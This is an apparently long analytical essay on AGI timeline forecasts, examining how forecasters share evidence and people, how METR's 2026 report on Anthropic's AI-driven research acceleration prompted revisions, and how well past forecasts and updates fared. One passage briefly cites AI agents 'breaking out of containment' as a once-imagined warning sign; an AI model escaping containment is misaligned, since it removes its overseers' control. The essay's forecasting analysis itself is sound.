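Nearly all forecasters of AGI rely on the same few pieces of evidence. They saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 come out, they use Epoch AI's figures on computation and METR's time horizons, and they read one another's forecasts. Many also know each other. Their forecasts may still be right, but anyone who treats each one as separate evidence will count some observations several times.

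### The shared inputs

Samotsvety, Lifland and the surveyed researchers all moved to much earlier dates around the time ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) came out. They were probably all reacting, at least in part, to these products. If language models lead less directly to AGI than they seemed to in 2023, all these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. But ChatGPT doesn't explain every change, because Cotra and the Metaculus forecasters had moved to earlier dates before it came out.

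Epoch AI's estimates of spending, chips and algorithmic progress went into its own Direct Approach, the 2025 rerun of Davidson's model and the 2026 check of Cotra's assumptions. Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The AI Futures Project's model now displays AI capability in ECI points by default, and Anthropic tracks its own models with an internal version called AECI.

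METR's time horizons are even more widely used. The AI Futures Project used them to estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, the Forecasting Research Institute based a LEAP question on them, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* derived a median of three years to AGI from them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI's growing part in its own development, cites them as evidence from outside the company. In autumn 2026, METR in turn relied on Anthropic's internal data for a report. Someone who reads both organisations' work could easily think that two independent sources had confirmed each other.

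Forecasters also treat each other's conclusions as evidence. In the XPT, for example, some teams cited the early dates of people who had studied AGI longest. In August 2026 Kokotajlo assumed that AI's help to programmers was growing more slowly than survey data suggested. According to the AI Futures Project, he was partly deferring to Lifland and to Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt. Deferring to well-informed colleagues may make a forecast more accurate, but it makes the forecast less useful as a check on those colleagues.

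### The shared people

Some people are involved in several of the methods. Lifland is a member of Samotsvety and co-wrote *AI 2027* and the models that followed it. Benjamin Todd reviewed five groups of forecasters for 80,000 Hours, is a LEAP panelist, and is one of the people whose dates FutureSearch tracks. FutureSearch also contributed to the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*. Cotra wrote the biological anchors model and now works at METR. Matthew Barnett wrote Metaculus's general AI question and later worked at Epoch AI with Ege Erdil.

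They also discuss their views before they publish. When METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, Cotra (2026) thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own revision four days later. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on the essay that announced Patel's change of mind. A sponsor's notice in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) advertises an October panel on the intelligence explosion with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, a founder of Epoch AI.

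None of this proves that any forecaster copied another. Lifland was one of several forecasters at Samotsvety, and Erdil has heard Kokotajlo's arguments and still puts full automation in 2040. But a majority view is most informative when people write down their answers before hearing anyone else's, which these forecasters did not do.

### One report and many revisions

METR's study of Anthropic prompted the revisions of November 2026. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating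 AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), although AI companies give it free use of their models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main published evidence is Anthropic's AECI:

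| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

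METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

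The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 greatly affects the estimate of AI's contribution. If AI caused 80% of the excess over the old pace, its contribution is about 1.7 at the higher figure, which is the number Lifland and colleagues used, and about 1.3 at the lower one. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so a contribution of 1.3 would hardly have surprised him.

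Anthropic had already published its own estimates, at least 1.5 and about 1.7, in documents accompanying two recent models. METR's headline figure is therefore partly an update of a number that Anthropic had calculated from the same index. METR's independent contribution is its judgment of evidence that nobody else can see, and it has been willing to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

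### Who changed their minds, and why

Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest reason for their revision. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, although she had not worked on it or seen the unredacted version. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz lists Christiano's new predictions among the reactions to METR.

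Cotra then estimated how much AI must be speeding up researchers. AI improves through better methods as well as more training computation, and METR had ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause. To double the overall pace, methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra took a range of 4 to 9. She then raised her estimate to about 10, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which she thinks fits "surprisingly well".

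The match is weaker than it looks because both numbers describe the same company and the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. At the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the same steps give a labor speed-up of between 2 and 3 times before Cotra's final adjustment.

Other forecasters reached similar dates from the same company's data. Anthropic had reported that its AI, Claude, was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Todd extrapolated this data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year, "lining up with other methods". One of those methods, in the update by Lifland and colleagues, extrapolates Anthropic's graph of automation levels and gives late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Two people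 who extend the same data should get similar dates, so their agreement is little more than a check on the arithmetic. Several other methods in that update also start from METR's estimate for Anthropic or from staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

Patel gave a broader set of reasons. He called AI's rapid progress in mathematics "a really important update", and much of his essay explains why AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does well. But he put METR's report and Anthropic's automation figures before mathematics. He also cited OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000 within one summer. His revision therefore shares some evidence with the others but does not depend on Anthropic alone.

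Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. He suspects many of the revisions were belated corrections and worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

November's revisions therefore provide little more evidence than a single new observation, though that observation may be very important. Someone who had already read METR's report should hardly have changed their own estimate further on learning that Cotra, Lifland and Christiano had revised theirs after reading it.

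METR also studied only one company, Anthropic. The fastest company matters most, because AGI arrives when the first company builds it. But the figure for all developers' models is lower, so Anthropic's pace may not represent the whole industry's. If METR had spent those eleven weeks at a company making steady progress, the same forecasters might have had no reason to move their dates earlier.

Forecasters can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was when they debated on Patel's podcast three weeks after METR's report.

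### Three methods inside one model

Three months earlier, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project had dated the AC in three ways, by extending trends in METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). The dates were close together, and its forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this agreement made them "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had "independently" given basically the same answer. He had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give.

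That rules out deliberate tuning, but the methods still had a great deal in common:

| | Coding uplift | Revenue | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | A guess of 2, informed by a METR study, an Anthropic staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate | Company revenue | METR's tests |
| Growth | Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted for colleagues' opinions | Past growth, lowered because the authors expect a slowdown | METR's trend |
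| Level that counts as an AC | A guess of 20 in the simple version; the full model infers it | A guess | A guess |
| Conversion to a date | The AI Futures Model | The same model | The same model |

Each method sets how capable AI must be to count as an AC. One simulation then turns that level into a date, using the same assumptions about computing power, staff and AI's help with research for all three methods. Suppose all three imply that an AC is two years away at the present pace. If effective compute grows a third more slowly than the simulation assumes, all three estimates become three years, so the methods still agree.

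The guesses also leave forecasters a lot of freedom. The authors expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. If it grows sixfold, someone who thinks an AC would bring in ten times as much revenue as the authors assume gets a date 15 months later. Nobody has a good way to tell which revenue figure is right.

The staff surveys behind the uplift estimate are also weak evidence. Estimated uplift was 1.25 with one model and 4 with another that Anthropic began using internally about five months later, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026) had warned in May that an Anthropic staff survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

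The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, but the three authors' medians for the AC were up to 26 months apart after each had adjusted the model's output by judgment. The date seems to have depended more on the forecaster than on the method.

The authors admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views when they chose the inputs. They tried to choose them before looking at the results. The one exception was that Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. A stronger test would have a different person apply each method and fix its inputs before seeing any date.

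Kokotajlo found another match in the grading of *AI 2027*, which implied an AC in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the story's pace. He moved his forecast one month earlier because of it. But the grading also draws on estimates of coding uplift and revenue, so it repeats some of the evidence in the table.

In November the same authors accepted an estimate of AI's acceleration that was very unlikely under their August model. If that estimate is right, all three methods relied on a model that was badly wrong about AI's effect on research, and their agreement did not reveal the error.

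### The signals that overlap least

Revenue is the most distinct of the August inputs because it depends on what customers pay, not on benchmarks or staff opinions. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing.

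This apparent acceleration could arise without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies with revenues of 10 and 1 grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Revenue is therefore good evidence that AI is becoming more useful very quickly, but weaker evidence that progress has sped up. The combined revenue also depends more and more on Anthropic.

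Evidence from mathematics depends less on the forecasters. A correct proof of an open problem doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity, and the AI can't have found the answer in its training data if nobody had solved the problem before. Patel describes AI reaching gold-medal level in a school competition in 2025 and then, in 2026, taking 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Solving such a problem is strong evidence against the idea that AI has only become better at tests.

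Mathematics shares one weakness with METR's tasks, because both consist mostly of well-defined problems with checkable answers. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs less of those abilities, because AI companies care mainly about whether a new method works. Even if he is right about AI research, AGI also has to do the many jobs in which success is hard to check.

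The 2023 survey of AI researchers predates METR's time horizons, and few of its respondents had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people. They had seen the same products as everyone else, and their estimated date moved much earlier, but only to 2047. Long-term interest rates reflect the decisions of investors, most of whom have no connection to AI forecasting, and these rates show no widespread expectation of explosive growth within ten years.

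The more independent signals support the view that AI is improving fast, and mathematics and the survey fit the view that it has improved faster than people expected. None of them alone points to AGI in 2027 or 2028. The forecasts of AGI in those years come mostly from a small group who share data, models and drafts.

### How many sources is that?

Any figure for the effective number of sources is a judgment, since nobody can measure how strongly the errors in AGI dates are correlated. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 seems reasonable for the errors of eight forecasting methods: the researcher surveys, LEAP, Metaculus, teams such as Samotsvety, models based on computing power, and extrapolations of time horizons, of coding uplift and of revenue. The correlation is unlikely to be much lower, given how much the methods share, or much higher, because methods with nearly the same errors would not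 give dates more than twenty years apart, even after allowing for their different definitions.

With those correlations, the eight methods are equivalent to about 1.5 to 2.6 independent ones. The three methods of August 2026 have far more in common. At correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, they are equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.4 independent ones.

Another extrapolation of Anthropic's data would add almost nothing to these totals. Doing a study like METR's at Google DeepMind or OpenAI would add more, because it could show that the acceleration at Anthropic was not happening elsewhere. It would be especially useful if the company let METR publish the evidence.

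## Did forecasters underestimate progress and revise too slowly?

AGI forecasts share so much evidence that their agreement is a poor test of whether they are right. Short-range forecasts allow a better check because their outcomes are soon known. Since 2021, forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical results, and enough of these questions have resolved to show whether they tended to underestimate progress. It is harder to tell whether they also revised their forecasts too slowly.

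### Predicting a mathematics test

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and his group launched a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, which consists of competition math problems and on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for the best score on June 30 of each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question.

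Forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the best score was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark, but slower on a fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

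Hypermind limited how wide a distribution its users could enter, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Google published its 50.3% score on MATH on June 30, the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. A single resolved question is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster, even when the error is huge.

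*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) graded the forecasts Steinhardt had registered for the second year. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at his 41st and 66th percentiles, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. Metaculus did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining two published methods should give about 74%.

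*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, wrongly cites the 41st-percentile result as another case of forecasters underestimating progress. A result below the median means that the forecast was too high, though this one was still well calibrated.

### Researchers and the unsolved problem

ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, also includes milestones whose predicted dates can be checked. In 2017 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that respondents expected many of them within ten years, and that the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were. Grace and colleagues set a fairly low bar, telling respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, even if no lab would choose to.

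80,000 Hours points out that the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. In the 2023 survey the date was 2025, although AI could arguably already do it. Part of this error may come from the survey's design. The team kept tasks on the list even if it thought AI had already done them, and respondents could only give dates from the present onwards, so if some said "now" and others said "in ten years", the combined date had to fall in the future.

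That explanation can't account for the error on mathematics. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

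LEAP's forecasts for mathematics were less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd, who is on the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this one result doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. A quarter of its experts had also given at least an even chance by 2030.

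### Four surprises in the superforecasters' tournament

Of the 172 questions in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, 38 had known outcomes by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
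| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since better language models led to all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Even without independence, the chance that all four happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3% chance.

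The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as machines actually captured. The participants' underestimates of AI therefore weren't part of a general habit of expecting too little technological change.

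Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the algorithm. Part of the algorithm's success came from questions about slow-moving quantities, where extending the trend is hard to beat. Still, the result supports using trends to forecast the next few years of AI progress.

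### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who already expected rapid progress did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of that year in a survey run by a project called AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
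|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
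| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The biggest miss was on revenue. The survey gave its participants an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19 billion. The companies' revenue grew almost fivefold.

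LEAP's panelists were further off on FrontierMath, even though they made their forecasts more than six months later. In August 2025 Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

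Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at low scores. Early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

LEAP's panel also expected time horizons to grow too slowly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

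The experts' 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the long-run trend. Doubling every four months, closer to the recent pace, would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd had predicted six. The experts' date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon implies an even slower pace after that, with only one doubling every three years or so. (Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.)

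In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten of her own predictions for the year with help from AI models. In each of five areas, she had given AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. By mid-August AI had beaten a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably write a simple visual novel. It had also proved publishable theorems, though it perhaps couldn't yet write them up well enough for a top journal, and it was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

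She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look reasonable, though. They implied that AI would complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of December. By August it had completed roughly three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

### Who expected too much?

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Only company leaders mostly overestimated AI. He estimated that things they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at, though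 events have moved somewhat more slowly than it predicted.

AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website, judges famous predictions more harshly. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one as correct, a forecast of Olympiad gold in 2025. The other four overstated what AI would do, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so it tends to find overclaiming. Todd's scoring leans the other way because it includes many benchmarks, on which AI has improved unusually fast.

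Forecasts of economic effects have held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. AI use at work grew only a little faster than expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Revenue, the main exception among measures of AI's usefulness, grew much faster than expected, although $100 billion a year is still small next to the world economy.

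### Does early success on benchmarks mean early AGI?

The scored forecasts show that AI progressed faster on measurable tasks than most people expected. The date of AGI also depends on how much remains to be done, which no benchmark measures.

Suppose Mara, the invented forecaster, thinks AGI is 12 years away. She then learns from tests that AI is progressing 1.4 times as fast as she had assumed. If that applies to everything AGI requires, the wait falls to about eight and a half years. But suppose the tests cover only some of the necessary abilities, and others, such as managing a long project with many people, are improving no faster than she had assumed. AGI's arrival then depends on the slowest ability, and it is still 12 years away.

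Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can disagree about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate, though the later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil expects AGI later than Eli Lifland largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how much progress AGI still requires, rather than because he expects low scores.

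The XPT does not help us choose between them. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity. Forecasts of AGI dates pose the same problem of judging distant forecasts by near ones. A further check will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

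Benchmark results that come early should still move a forecast of AGI somewhat. Say Mara gives AGI a 25% chance by 2031, and thinks a result like 94% on FrontierMath in 2026 was 1.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Her probability should rise to 33%. Cotra was similarly cautious, and didn't think the early arrival of easier milestones meant she should automatically raise her estimates for extreme ones. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are also the easiest for AI.

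Some people should revise their estimates more because of what they said beforehand. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium problems as signs that it was time to panic. He accuses people who now dismiss those events of changing the test each time AI passes it. Choosing a test in advance prevents excuses afterwards, but it doesn't make the test a good one. People once expected a machine that could beat the world chess champion to be broadly intelligent, and they were wrong.

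### Why good revisions are unpredictable

Forecasters who underestimate progress will later have to revise their forecasts. If they keep revising in the same direction, that may suggest they are reacting too slowly, an idea that probability theory makes precise.

Suppose Mara gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and a report on AI progress comes out tomorrow. She thinks it is equally likely to contain good or bad news about AI's speed. If good news would raise her probability to 30%, bad news must lower it to 10%, so that the average is still 20%. If she expected to be at 30% whatever the report contained, she should move to 30% today. In general,

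probability now = average of the probabilities she might hold later

where each later probability counts according to how likely she thinks it is. FutureSearch applied this rule in April 2026, after many forecasters had moved their dates earlier. Its author had a feeling of knowing which way the next revision would go, and took that as a reason to revise at once.

The rule concerns the average change, so a forecast can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Mara's forecast might have an 80% chance of rising from 20% to 22% and a 20% chance of falling to 12%. It will probably rise, but on average it will still be 20%.

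A forecaster's median year for AGI can be expected to move earlier even if she has made no mistake. Suppose Mara gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2060 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2030, and will find out next week which is right. Her median today is 2060. Next week it will be either 2060 or 2030, so on average it will move 12 years earlier. Medians that drift earlier are therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, and the probability of AGI by a fixed year is a better measure to track.

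Even a long rise in that probability can be innocent. If Mara starts at 20%, how likely is she ever to reach 50%? Imagine 100 unrelated questions on which she gives 20%. If her probabilities are sound, about 20 of the events will happen. Of the questions on which she later reaches 50%, at least half should come true. If 60 questions reached 50%, about 30 events would have to happen, which is too many. At most 40 can reach it. In general, the chance of ever rising from a probability p to a higher probability b is at most

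p ÷ b

so from 20% the chance of reaching 50% is at most 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The chance of reaching 90% is at most 22%.

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She also changed what she required of the AI, but even without such a change, a perfectly rational forecaster who started at 15% could have up to a 43% chance of reaching 35% at some point. One such rise is therefore at most weak evidence of error. Ten independent rises would strongly indicate error, but AGI forecasters share so much evidence that they amount to about two independent sources. Two independent rises from 20% to 50% could happen up to 16% of the time without any error.

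### Testing for slow revision

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus tested forecasters who had repeatedly predicted the same event, such as economic growth in a particular year. If they used their information efficiently, one revision should not help to predict the next. He found that revisions were often followed by more in the same direction, which suggested that forecasters responded too slowly to new information.

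The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a different test in 2021. They measured how much a probability moves by squaring each change and adding up the squares, and measured uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, total movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. These are some paths from a starting probability of 20%:

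| Path | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to 100% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Straight to 0% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Up to 100% in steps of ten points | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| To 50%, back to 20%, to 50% and back to 20% | 0.36 | 0 |

A forecaster who goes straight from 20% to certainty should end at 100% one time in five and at 0% the other four, so the average movement is 0.16, as the test requires. Too little movement, as in the third path, is typical of slow updating. The zigzag in the last row is typical of overreaction, because the forecaster moves a lot without becoming any more certain.

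Both tests need many forecasts, but AGI forecasters have published only a few revisions each. Most of these are revisions of medians, and some came with a new definition or model. For now, the tests are more useful for knowing what to look for than for answering the question.

### Slow updating, real surprises or new forecasters?

Turnover among forecasters can explain only a small part of the earlier dates. It affected Metaculus in 2022, but FutureSearch tracks the same people throughout, and the LEAP experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimates of AI's impact.

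Forecasters may instead have been genuinely surprised several times in a row. Several errors can also come from a single wrong guess, as in Todd's case. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so it was sensible to forecast between that trend and the earlier, slower one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low on several benchmarks at once. He says that he had corrected for this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

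Some forecasters also overlooked public information, which is direct evidence of slow updating. In the XPT's opening stage, around July 2022, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. The record was already 50.3%, and they had apparently missed it. Hypermind's forecasters set their 2023 median for MMLU below what existing methods could probably achieve. LEAP's experts predicted time horizons using a growth rate well below the one in METR's recent data.

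Sarma and colleagues add that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year of Steinhardt's contest, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Some of the researchers' apparent improvement may be due to a change in Steinhardt's evidence. In the first year he relied on hallway conversations with them, and in the second he had formal predictions from people who had chosen to make them.

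Nearly all the forecasters who revised their AGI dates in 2025 moved them later. If they had simply been catching up slowly with the advances of 2023 and 2024, they should have kept moving their dates earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had thought large jumps in progress were possible in 2025, but they did not come. Moving later made sense even though progress was fast, because forecasters should revise according to how progress compares with what they expected.

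So slow updating can't explain all the changes. In some cases, the reversal looks more like overreaction. Metaculus's median for general AI shifted to a date about three years later and then returned almost exactly to where it had started, a zigzag that Augenblick and Rabin's test would flag. But one zigzag can happen by chance, and part of the AI Futures Project's shift to later dates came from its new model.

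The evidence for slow updating is stronger in 2026. In April, August and November, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates earlier. FutureSearch's author had guessed in April that the next revision would go the same way as the last, and for these two forecasters the next two revisions did. That would happen a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely. Cotra also raised her estimate of AI's time horizons in a March essay, and acknowledged in its title that she had underestimated AI "again".

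The record suggests that superforecasters and surveyed researchers were slow to use public information about AI's abilities. But for the specialists who publish AGI dates, a few large surprises explain their revisions about as well as slow updating does.

### Were November's revisions overdue?

Mowshowitz thinks many specialists also revised too slowly. When they moved their AGI dates earlier in response to METR's report on Anthropic, he agreed with the direction of the change but wrote, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He asked what people had expected METR to find, given what the companies had already said.

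The rule can be applied to his question. Suppose that before the report, a forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would take over AI research by the end of 2028. She would move to 75% if METR confirmed a large acceleration and to 30% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent only if she gave confirmation a 44% chance. If she thought confirmation was 80% likely, she should already have been at 66%, and most of her later rise to 75% would be overdue.

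Lifland and colleagues call the acceleration "very unexpected", and even the most aggressive version of their August model had given it less than a 4% chance. On their account, they revised their forecast in response to real news. But Anthropic had published estimates of a similar size before METR did. Outsiders have good reason to discount a company's claims about its own progress, and METR's judgment removed some of that doubt. Discounting the company's figure so steeply that it gets only a 4% chance is much harder to justify.

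Mowshowitz is therefore probably right about part of the revision, though nobody can say how much without knowing what each forecaster expected beforehand. His criticism applies more clearly to the LEAP experts who predicted a 3.4-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, because public data that didn't depend on any company's claims should already have led them to expect a longer one.

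## What can none of the methods tell us?

Even if every forecasting method independently gave the same year for AGI, they could all be wrong.

### The step nobody has seen

All forecasters start from something observable, such as test scores or spending on chips, to predict when a machine that doesn't exist will be built. They have to decide for themselves how much more progress that machine would require.

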